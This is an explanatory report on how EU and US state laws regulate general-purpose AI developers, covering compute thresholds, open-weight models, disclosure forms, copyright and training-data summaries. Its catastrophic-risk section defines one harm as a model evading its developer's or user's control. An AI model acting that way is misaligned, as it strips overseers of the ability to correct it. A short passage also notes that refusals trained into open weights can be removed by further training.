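# Safety testing and transparency duties for general-purpose AI models, including models with public weights

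## What are general-purpose models and open weights?

A general-purpose AI model is a model trained on a broad range of data that can do many tasks and that businesses can build into many products. Chatbots and coding assistants run on such models. Since 2025, the European Union and several US states have enacted or brought into force legal duties for the companies that develop them. Developers must publish information about their models, assess the most capable ones for severe risks, and report serious incidents to the authorities.

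Before these laws, such work was mostly a matter of company policy. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped to produce, found that most risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were beginning to turn some of the practices into law. It counted 12 companies that in 2025 published or updated a safety framework, a document on how a developer assesses and limits severe risks.

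Some developers keep a model on their own servers and let customers send it requests. Others publish the model as files that anyone can download, run and alter. Many of the new duties apply to both, but a developer that publishes its model has far less control over what others do with it.

### Training, weights and compute

A language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that uses them. When someone types a question, the program turns the words into numbers, combines those with the weights in a long series of multiplications and additions, and calculates a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. It selects one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a weight much as an engineer would, as a number that training adjusts and that helps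 determine the output for a given input.

Developers train a model by starting with random weights and running a program over an enormous collection of data. For each passage, the program compares the model's prediction of the next token with the actual next token, calculates how a small change in each weight would have reduced the error, and shifts all the weights slightly in that direction. After trillions of tokens, the model can produce fluent prose or working code, though no engineer chose any individual weight. Testing matters so much in the laws because a developer cannot reliably tell from the weights, or from its own plans, everything a new model will be able to do, and has to run the model to find out.

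Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training, which engineers count in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common rule of thumb for language models is:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

The six comes from roughly two operations per weight to make each prediction and four more to work out the corrections. A model with one billion weights, trained on 17 trillion tokens, therefore takes about 10^23 FLOP. The European Commission's guidance on the EU's AI Act also treats 10^23 FLOP as typical for a model of this size trained on a large dataset. Compute is a crude measure of what a model can do, but developers can estimate it before training starts, and European and American lawmakers use it to identify the largest models.

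Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on far less data. Developers use it to turn a model that only predicts text into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses certain requests. They often add reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's outputs and adjusts the weights so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Bengio and colleagues report that capability improvements increasingly come from this kind of work after the initial training run, and from letting models use more computing power when answering.

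When fine-tuning teaches a model to refuse requests, that behavior is stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned. Anyone who has the weights can train the model further to weaken or remove the refusals.

### Models and the products built on them

A model on its own is of little use to most customers. A firm that sells a tool for reviewing contracts, for example, may build it on another company's model. The firm writes the interface, connects the tool to the client's documents, adds standing instructions about what to look for, and perhaps fine-tunes the model on old contracts. Under the AI Act, the finished tool is an AI system and the firm is a downstream provider, a business that builds a system on someone else's general-purpose model. Thousands of products can use the same model. A developer may also sell products that run on its own model, such as a chatbot.

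The distinction determines which duties each company has. If the model tends to invent legal citations, the contract tool will probably do so too, and the tool's maker never saw the model's training data or early tests. So the AI Act gives the model's developer a set of duties separate from the rules for finished systems. According to the European Commission, one of these is to give downstream providers documentation on the model's intended tasks, technical requirements, inputs and outputs, and training data, so that they can understand the model's limits and meet their own obligations.

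US state laws use the term "foundation model" for much the same thing. California defines it as a model that is trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinct tasks. A program that only plays chess does not qualify. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeat the definition almost word for word. The European guidance starts from more concrete signs, namely whether the model generates language, or makes images or video from text, and how much compute went into it. The Commission still allows for exceptions, because a large model can turn out to be narrow and a small one general.

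### Access through servers and downloadable weights

Most of the best-known models run on servers that the developer owns or rents. Customers use them through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. The customer's text goes to the server, and only the model's answer comes back. Because the weights stay on the server, the developer can log requests, block some of them with a separate filter, close abusive accounts, correct a fault for every user at once, or withdraw the model.

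An open-weight model is one whose weights the public can download, whatever the licence terms. At two bytes per weight, a model with 100 billion weights takes up about 200 gigabytes. That fits on an ordinary external drive, although running the model at a useful speed takes several specialised chips. When someone runs the model on their own machine, the developer doesn't see the requests sent to it. The developer can publish a corrected version, but cannot make anyone install it and cannot recall existing copies. The licence may forbid certain uses, which gives the developer grounds to sue over a breach, but the developer has no practical way to detect one.

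Many users want open-weight models because the developer no longer controls how they are used. A hospital can run an open-weight model without sending patient records to another company, and a researcher can examine or modify the model directly instead of judging it by its answers. The European Commission acknowledges that openly released models support research and innovation and offer some transparency by their nature.

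Open-weight and open-source models differ, though people often use the terms interchangeably. Under the EU rules, the developer of an open-source model must publish its weights along with information on its architecture (the arrangement of its calculations) and its use. The developer must also release the model under a licence that freely allows access, use, modification and distribution, and must not make money from it. A model that anyone may download, but only for non-commercial purposes, is therefore open-weight but not open-source under the EU rules. The AI Act exempts developers of some open-source models from part of the paperwork.

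A model remains subject to the law when its weights are put online. The Commission counts a download as a way of placing a model on the EU market, alongside APIs, cloud services and integration into an application. California's statute similarly defines "deploy" to cover making a model available to others for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, all of which a public download allows.

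### Transparency, safety testing and accountability

The duties on developers fall into three broad kinds.

When a developer releases one of the largest models, California's law requires the developer to publish a transparency report describing the model. The report must include the release date, the languages the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on using it. A business can read the report when deciding whether to build on the model.

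Safety testing means finding out what a model can do before it is released to the public. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to carry out adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously. For example, a developer might ask chemists to try to get the model to give workable instructions for making a nerve agent, and strengthen its safeguards if they succeed.

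Accountability means answering for the model afterwards. In California, for example, if a developer loses control of one of the largest models and someone is injured as a result, the developer must report the incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The Attorney General can seek a civil penalty for breaches of the law.

A single document can serve more than one of these purposes. In California, a large developer's transparency report must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, so the public learns something about the testing as well as the product.

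### Regulations, statutes, orders, codes and bills

A duty's legal force depends on the kind of instrument that contains it. An EU regulation, such as the AI Act, is law in every member state as soon as it applies, without national parliaments having to pass their own versions. The Commission's guidelines on the Act have less legal force. They explain how the Commission interprets the Act and will enforce it, but only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret it authoritatively.

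A US state statute is a law passed by the state legislature and usually signed by the governor. It can apply to companies based outside the state. New York's statute applies to models developed, deployed or operated "in whole or in part" in the state, so it covers a Californian developer with customers in Manhattan.

A bill is a proposed statute and binds nobody until it becomes law. The AI bills now before the US Congress are at that stage. The text can still change after a bill is signed. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, as its sponsor announced in the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025). Hochul had objected that the bill placed broad obligations on large models without being specific enough, and had already agreed changes with the legislature. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's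 *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the result as an alignment with California's law. The amending act repealed the 2025 article and replaced it with a new one, so commentary on the original RAISE Act often describes rules that will never apply.

An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. It cannot create new law as Congress can, and a later president can revoke it. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), issued on 2 June, told agencies to design a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The National Security Agency's director decides which models qualify, based on their cyberattack and defence capabilities. The order states that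 this part of it does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a set of commitments that a company may choose to sign. The Code is voluntary, but the AI Act duties it covers are compulsory. A developer that signs can use the Code to show that it meets those duties. One that doesn't sign must explain to the Commission why its own methods are adequate, and the Commission assesses the explanation.

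The present laws had several forerunners. In October 2023 President Joe Biden issued Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which President Donald Trump revoked on 20 January 2025. The EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024. That year California's legislature also passed SB 1047, which, according to the California State Assembly, covered models that cost at least $100 million in computing power to train and would have required their developers to set up governance programmes before training began. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report became the basis for SB 53. A later analysis by the California State Assembly called SB 53 much narrower than SB 1047.

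The main instruments now stand as follows.

| Instrument | Kind and legal status | Signed or published | When it applies | Source for start dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Regulation; binding | June 2024 | Duties for general-purpose models since 2 August 2025; enforcement with fines since 2 August 2026; models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 | European Commission |
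| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary code; a way to show compliance with the AI Act | July 2025 | Open to developers now; signatories had a year of leniency, until 2 August 2026 | European Commission |
| California SB 53 | State statute; binding | 29 September 2025 | Since 1 January 2026; some provisions from 1 January 2027 | National Law Review |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | State statute; binding once in effect | 19 December 2025; amendments 27 March 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | New York State Senate |
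| Illinois SB 315 | State statute; binding once in effect | 6 July 2026 | From 1 January 2027; safety framework and outside audit from 1 January 2028 | Illinois General Assembly |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Executive order; directs agencies, voluntary for developers | 2 June 2026 | Agencies had 60 days, until 1 August 2026, to design the access framework | White House |

In early December 2026, California's is the only one of the three state laws in effect. The Illinois act has the most demanding requirements. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies it as the first state law to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, but the earliest of those audits is more than a year away.

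## Which models and developers are covered?

The laws sort models mainly by training compute. The EU has two thresholds, at 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP, and the European Commission can also decide to place a model in the upper class. California, New York and Illinois have a single threshold at 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's upper threshold, and then separate the developers of models above it by revenue.

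### The EU's two steps

The AI Act defines a general-purpose model by its "significant generality" but sets no numerical threshold. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language (as text or speech) or turn text into images or video.

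The compute threshold is only indicative. A speech-transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP meets both the compute and output criteria, but it is not general-purpose because it does only one task. The Commission first proposed a lower threshold, then raised it after deciding that the Act should not cover the smallest models among its examples, which were research models from universities and non-profits.

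The duties apply to the "provider", the company that develops the model and places it on the EU market under its own name. They apply wherever the company is based and whether or not it charges for the model. The European Commission says that even a model a company uses only internally can be covered if that use is essential to a product or service for others. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model is usually not covered, because the Commission treats it as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

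The second step concerns systemic risk, for which the legal criterion is "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them. In the Commission's reading, the capability standard rises as the best models improve. Developers of models in this class have the same duties as every general-purpose developer, and must also evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The exemptions for open-source models do not apply to these models.

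A model below the 10^25 compute threshold still belongs to the class with heavier duties if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) reads the Act a little more narrowly, requiring that the model also pose a systemic risk as the Act defines it. That means a significant effect on the EU market, through the model's reach or through harm to health, safety, rights or society, that can spread at scale.

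### Notification, rebuttal and designation

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model's training compute passing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. Developers usually know in advance, because they reserve chips long before a large training run. The Commission therefore expects them to estimate the total before the run starts and to notify it then if the estimate is over the threshold. If the estimate is under, they must keep tracking the total. A developer that uses 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP on the initial run and another 10^24 on reinforcement learning has passed the threshold and must notify the Commission within two weeks.

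In the notification, the developer gives the estimate to two significant figures and explains how it arrived at that figure. It can also argue that the model, exceptionally, does not belong in the class, for example by using benchmark results, or forecasts if training is not finished, to show that the model falls well short of the most advanced ones. The burden of proof is on the developer. The Commission won't accept the argument that safeguards have made the model safe, because in its view such a model still poses systemic risks and the safeguards are part of the developer's duty to manage them.

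Filing arguments doesn't suspend the duties. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the duties have applied since the model met the condition. If it accepts the arguments, the duties end when the developer learns of the decision, but the developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts. It weighs criteria in an annex to the Act, including the model's training data, kinds of input and output, benchmark results and number of users, and only one criterion concerns compute. The developer must comply as soon as it learns of the decision, and can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. If a developer fails to notify the Commission of a model when required, the Commission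 can designate the model and fine the developer.

Developers of models placed on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The amendments of July 2026 did not change this deadline, according to Mondaq's *AI Act Implementation*. They mainly postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems. The Commission does not expect developers to retrain these older models if doing so is impossible or disproportionately burdensome, but they must disclose and justify any gaps that remain.

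### The test in California, New York and Illinois

The three state laws apply to frontier models, meaning foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Anyone who trains one is a frontier developer. A frontier developer is a large frontier developer, with heavier duties, if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

The Illinois law shows how the two levels differ. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), every frontier developer must publish a basic transparency report for each new model and report critical safety incidents. Large developers must also publish a safety framework, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and pay for an annual audit. Because revenue determines which developers count as large, a start-up with billions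 of dollars from investors but few sales has only the basic duties, however large its model. The EU's classification has no revenue test.

Levi and colleagues write that New York also requires more than $100 million in computing costs, but the law firm Crowell & Moring does not mention this condition. A bill before the US Congress would sort developers into its own size tiers, and South Korea has a separate compute threshold.

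### Estimating a model's training compute

Training a model takes roughly six operations per weight (often called a parameter) for each training token. This estimate is accurate enough to tell whether most models are above or below a compute threshold.

For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, training compute is 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. This is far above the EU's lower threshold and a little under two-thirds of the upper one.

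Training a model with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens takes about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is nearly four times the EU's threshold for systemic risk and well under half the state threshold.

The third case is a mixture-of-experts model. The developer divides many of its weights into groups, called experts, and a small part of the model selects a few groups for each token. The estimate should include only the active parameters, meaning those used for a given token. With 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion tokens, the result is about 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP. Such a model might have a trillion parameters in total, and using that number in the formula would give 9.3 × 10^25 FLOP, wrongly placing the model far over the EU's upper threshold.

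| Model | Training compute | Duties under the EU AI Act | Duties under the US state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 6.3 × 10^24 | General-purpose: documentation, copyright policy, summary of training content | None |
| 405 billion parameters, 15.6 trillion tokens | 3.8 × 10^25 | The same, plus notification, evaluation, risk assessment, incident reporting and cybersecurity | None |
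| 32 billion active parameters, 15.5 trillion tokens | 3.0 × 10^24 | General-purpose: documentation, copyright policy, summary of training content | None |

To reach the state threshold, a developer would need something like a trillion active parameters and 17 trillion tokens.

The Commission also accepts an estimate from hardware, which multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the share of that speed they achieved. One of its examples is an image model that took 200,000 hours of chip time. At a peak of 300 trillion operations a second and 50% use, the total is about 10^23 FLOP, which is the lower threshold. The Commission allows an error of up to 30% with either method. An error of that size would not change the class of any of the three models in the table.

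Whether a model reaches a compute threshold can depend on which computation is counted. For the 10^25 threshold, the Commission counts the initial training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and the generation of private synthetic data (text that a model writes for use in training). If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, all 100 count. The Commission excludes safety tests, failed experiments and the training of separate models that only score outputs. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that California's total similarly includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications.

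### Open-weight models above the thresholds

Developers often keep secret how much computation they used to train a model, so outsiders have to estimate it. The most thorough public list comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of computing in AI. The list includes 33 models that probably took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, the newest from mid-2025. At least four of them have downloadable weights.

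| Open-weight model | Developer | Epoch AI's estimate (FLOP) | Precision of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-405B | Meta | 3.8 × 10^25 | High |
| Grok-2 | xAI | 3.0 × 10^25 | High |
| Mistral Large 2 | Mistral AI | 2.1 × 10^25 | Low |
| Nemotron-4 340B | Nvidia | 1.8 × 10^25 | High |

All four are over the EU's threshold for systemic risk, but none is near the state threshold of 10^26. The only models on the list with estimates above the state threshold are xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26. Both companies launched those models as services on their own servers.

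The list is probably incomplete. Epoch believes another 22 models are under 10^25 but could not rule out that they exceed it. When a developer discloses too little to calculate compute directly, Epoch estimates it from benchmark scores. For models with known compute, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so a model estimated at 1.5 × 10^25 could easily be below the threshold.

The formula gives some guidance for releases since mid-2025. Tramel (2026) lists the active parameters and training tokens of large open-weight models. DBRX, a mixture-of-experts model from the software company Databricks, has 36 billion active parameters and 12 trillion tokens, which gives 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP. xAI's Grok-1 has 79 billion active parameters but an undisclosed number of tokens; it would have needed about 21 trillion to reach 10^25 FLOP, the EU's upper threshold. A model with 32 billion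 active parameters would need 52 trillion tokens to pass that threshold and more than 500 trillion to pass the states' threshold. Mixture-of-experts models can therefore be very large and still fall below both thresholds.

Several open-weight models were trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Public estimates don't establish that any used more than 10^26, but they can't rule it out because training runs have grown so fast since mid-2025.

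### Is compute a good measure of danger?

Critics of the thresholds say that compute measures the resources used to train a model, while the law is concerned with what the model can do. Training methods improve, so a developer can reach the same capability with fewer operations each year. Qwen-2.5 72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train. When Epoch checked its method for estimating compute from benchmark scores, the model's scores matched those expected from 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold. This example is limited evidence, because the same method underestimated the compute used to train Llama 3.1-405B.

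Distillation is a harder problem for the EU's rules. A developer trains a small model on the outputs of a stronger one, and the small model acquires much of the stronger one's ability at a fraction of the cost. The Commission does not count the compute used to train the stronger model. Suppose a developer uses a 405-billion-parameter model to generate a trillion tokens of private training text. At two operations per parameter for each token, that adds about 8 × 10^23 FLOP to the small model's total, which excludes the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP used to train the large model.

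Developers can also let a model do more computation when it answers, which training compute does not measure. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites research by Pistillo and Villalobos that identifies this as one of four ways to get frontier capabilities from a model below a training threshold. The others are fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models and expanding an existing model. California's legislators acknowledged in their findings, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), that models from smaller companies or models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require more legislation.

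Defenders mostly concede that the measure is crude. *Training Compute Thresholds*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI, calls compute an imperfect proxy for risk and defends it only as a first filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look. Compute suits that purpose because it is a single number, it correlates with capability, and developers know it early. The Commission can therefore learn about a large model during training, before there is a model whose capabilities can be tested.

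GovAI's analysis also argues that outsiders can verify compute, but this argument is weaker. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), no existing regime has an independent technical way to check that a reported compute figure is accurate or that a developer has disclosed all its training runs. In November 2026, a group of civil society organisations asked EU leaders to build that capacity (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

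The European Commission can designate a strong model as posing systemic risk even if its training compute is below the threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could do this for ESM3, a model that designs proteins, partly because of the unusual kind of data it takes in and produces. ESM3's training took 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold. The Commission would first have to agree that a protein model is general-purpose, and its guidelines exclude models that only simulate weather or physical systems.

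Designation also depends on someone noticing the model. The scientific panel has existed only since June 2026, and at its meeting on 23 November it was still deciding the scope of its initial work, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The designation power resolves the objection in law, but it will do so in practice only if the Commission looks for capable models whose developers had no duty to notify it. The three states have no equivalent power in their 10^26 test, so a distilled model below that figure is not covered, however capable it is.

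### Revising the EU threshold

The threshold can also be too broad. Lawmakers chose 10^25 in 2023, when very few models had reached it. A model that just passes it today may be well behind the best. Bertin Martens of the think tank Bruegel expects hundreds of models to pass it within a few years and doubts that the Commission knows how to supervise them, according to UDN's *歐盟AI法規面臨競爭與企業出走壓力 智庫籲重審標準*. The states will face the same problem later. Crowell & Moring cite projections of about 30 models above 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. California plans to revisit its definitions every year (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025).

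Article 51 of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It can do so by delegated act, a rule it makes itself without reopening the law. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Commission's research centre, proposed regular reviews with input from expert groups.

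The Commission has not yet changed the compute threshold. In July 2025 it planned to brief member states in September on an update, and France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note that listed a review of the threshold among the priorities for 2026 and gave lower priority to work on the other criteria for systemic risk. The Commission had still not committed to an update by April 2026, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). *Beyond Training*, from September 2026, lists 10^25 as the threshold in force.

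Raising the threshold would fix only part of the problem. At 10^26, all four open-weight models in the table above would lose the presumption of systemic risk, and the AI Office would have fewer ageing models to supervise. But distilled models would be no easier to catch, and more of the capable ones would fall below the threshold. Raising it makes sense only if the Commission becomes more willing to designate models, which requires criteria it has put off developing.

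## What must developers disclose?

Developers covered by these laws must document their models extensively, but the public sees only part of that documentation. Under the EU rules, developers give regulators the most detailed documents, but only on request. Companies that build on the model receive a shorter version, and everyone else can read a summary of the training data. The US state laws rely more on public documents, which deal mainly with safety.

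Article 53 of the AI Act lists the EU's basic requirements. The current text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 53*, requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for the authorities, inform downstream providers, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used for training. Developers of some open-source models don't have to prepare the documentation for authorities or for downstream providers.

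### Documents for regulators

The technical documentation describes how the developer trained and tested the model and gives the results of its evaluation. The developer must have it ready when the model goes on the EU market but doesn't file it anywhere. The AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these developers, can ask for parts of it. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Transparency Chapter* (2025), each request must state its legal basis and purpose and can cover only items strictly necessary for the task. National authorities, which may need the information to check a high-risk product built on the model, must go through the AI Office. Everyone who receives the information must keep it confidential.

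The Code comes with a standard form, the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, though signatories may record the same information in another format. For each field, the form specifies who may receive the answer. The table fills in some of the fields for a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, assuming training took 60 days.

| Field | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
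|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 7.0 × 10^10 | 50 to 100 billion | 50 to 100 billion |
| Training tokens | 1.5 × 10^13 | 2 × 10^13 | Nothing |
| Training compute | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | Nothing |
| Training time | 60 days, plus total chip-days | 1 to 3 months | Nothing |
| Energy used in training | Figure in megawatt-hours | The same figure | Nothing |
| How the developer obtained and selected data | About 300 words | The same text | Nothing |
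| How the developer cleaned and prepared data | About 300 words | The same text | The same text |

The AI Office can use these figures to check the reported compute. Multiplying the number of parameters by the number of training tokens, and then by six, should give roughly the same total, and the chip-days allow a second estimate. Because all the figures come from the developer, the check is more likely to catch careless errors than figures that were falsified to agree with each other.

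The form's written answers are short, with recommended lengths of 20 words on the model's architecture, 400 on the training process and 200 on the reasons for the main design choices. The form has no field for test results, even though Article 53 includes them in the technical documentation. The Code's safety chapter has further documentation requirements for models with systemic risk. For a model without systemic risk, a developer could complete every field without telling the AI Office how the model performed in tests, and the Office would have to request the results separately. Signatories must keep each old version of the documentation until ten years after the model went on the market.

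All three US state laws require large frontier developers to send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, according to the accounting firm KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026). Internal use could include running an unreleased model to write the company's own software.

The laws define catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. A model doesn't pose a catastrophic risk under these laws by discriminating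 against thousands of job applicants. California and Illinois exempt the summaries from their public-records laws, but KPMG lists no such exemption for New York.

From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer also may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois without a current disclosure statement on file, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The statement identifies the company, its Illinois offices, its owners and its contacts, but contains no information about the model. The company must renew it every year and pay a share of the agency's costs. KPMG lists this requirement as unique to Illinois, while the law firm Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes California and New York as having it too. California's SB 53 contains no such requirement, so the uncertainty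 is about New York.

### Documents for companies that build on the model

A firm that builds a contract-review tool on another company's model should receive documentation for the model without having to ask. The European Commission's *Annex XII* sets the minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policy, licence, input and output formats, and instructions for connecting it to other software. The developer must also disclose what type of data it used, where the data came from and how it prepared the data.

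The annex includes the number of parameters in this list, but developers who use the Code's form tell downstream providers only which of eight ranges the number falls in. They therefore disclose less than the plain wording of the Act suggests.

The form also has a description of the scope of the training data that the firm would probably want to read, but only the authorities receive it. It includes subject areas such as law and the countries and languages covered. The firm gets tick boxes on where the data came from, such as web crawling or user data, and the text on how the developer cleaned it. It could not tell from these whether the training data included many Polish contracts.

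If a downstream provider asks for more information, signatories must provide what it needs to understand the model's capabilities and limits or to comply with the Act, normally within 14 days. They may still withhold trade secrets.

### The copyright policy

EU copyright law lets anyone copy works they can lawfully access for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, unless the rights holder has expressly reserved that use. Article 53 requires developers to have a policy for complying with copyright law, and in particular for finding and respecting these reservations. They don't have to publish the policy, though the Code encourages them to publish a summary.

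The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Copyright Chapter* (2025) sets out specific practices for meeting the duty. Signatories' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, must not bypass paywalls and must skip websites that European courts or public authorities recognise as persistent, commercial-scale infringers. They must also obey widely adopted machine-readable signals, including robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner lists the pages crawlers should not visit. Signatories publish information about their crawlers and give rights holders a way to complain.

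These crawling commitments apply when a developer collects web pages itself or has someone else do so on its behalf. If the developer downloads a dataset that another organisation has already scraped, copyright law still applies, but the Code does not commit the developer to checking whether the original crawler respected the reservations. This is a large gap for developers that train mostly on such datasets.

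The chapter also requires signatories to take proportionate technical steps to stop their models from reproducing protected training material in an infringing way, and to prohibit infringing uses in their terms. Developers that release a model under an open-source licence cannot easily add such a prohibition, so they only have to alert users in the model's documentation instead.

Bruegel (2025) supported limits on reproducing protected works and on training with pirated content, but argued that the March 2025 draft still unnecessarily restricted access to training material. A developer that follows the final version of the copyright chapter can still face a copyright claim. The chapter states that following it does not amount to compliance with copyright law, which the courts interpret.

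### The public summary of training data

Every developer of a general-purpose model, including an open-source one, must publish a summary of the model's training content. Developers must use the official template for this summary, unlike the Code's form, which is optional. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) covers all stages of training, from the initial run to fine-tuning, and requires different levels of detail for different sources.

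| Source of data | What the developer must publish | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | Name and link for each dataset that makes up more than 3% of the public data for its medium; a general description of the others | Names of smaller datasets |
| Data licensed by rights holders | Whether it has licences, and for which media | Names of the licensors |
| Other private datasets | Names of the main ones that are publicly known; a general description of the rest | Names that are not public |
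| Web pages it crawled | Crawler names and behaviour, dates, types of website, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content | The other 90% of domains, and individual pages and works |
| User data | Whether it used prompts or data from its other products, and a description of those products | The amount of data from each product |
| Synthetic data | Names of any models on the market that generated it; information about other models used | The amount each model generated |

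The size ranges are broad. For text, a developer selects less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The middle range spans a factor of 10,000, and a model trained on 15 trillion tokens falls in the same range as one trained on 50 trillion. The developer doesn't have to disclose the proportions in which it mixed its sources.

The list of domains contains more detail. A large company that crawled two million domains would have to name 200,000 of them. A small company lists the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower, so it would name 1,000 for the same crawl.

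The summary's section on synthetic data can reveal some distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's outputs. The developer must name the stronger model if it is on the market, even though the EU's compute calculation leaves out that model's training. If the developer fills in the template honestly, a rival can see whether its model was used.

In the last part of the template, the developer describes how it respected copyright reservations and removed illegal material from the data. A developer must publish the summary on its website and everywhere it distributes the model, no later than the day the model goes on the EU market. If it trains the model further on new data, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026)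 found only five summaries as of 12 January 2026, none from a major developer.

California's separate training-data law, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI systems to post documentation about their training data whenever they make a new or substantially modified system available to Californians, according to CalMatters' *SB 53*. The law applies to systems released since the start of 2022 and has no compute threshold, so it covers many developers that the state's frontier law leaves out. The documentation is a high-level summary that must state whether the developer bought or licensed the data and whether it contains copyrighted material.

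### Trade secrets and copyright holders

Developers regard their choice of training data as one of their main commercial secrets. Competitors can rent the same chips and use similar architectures, so one that knew exactly which sources a better model used, and in what proportions, could copy much of the work. The Commission partly accepted this argument. It decided to require specific details only where someone needs them to exercise a legal right, and to protect information about how developers curate data. It allowed especially brief entries for licensed data because rights holders already know about the licences they signed.

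Copyright holders, such as a photographer who has reserved the right to text and data mining, need the information because they can object only after learning that a developer copied their work. The AI Office won't help them find out, because it checks whether the summary is complete and doesn't investigate individual works. The summary lists the top 10% of domains by how much content the developer took from them. That list will probably include a newspaper with millions of pages but not a photographer's small website.

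If a developer trains on a ready-made web collection such as Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, it reports the collection as a public dataset and doesn't have to list the domains inside it. The photographer might find the website in the archive but still not know whether the developer kept the site after filtering.

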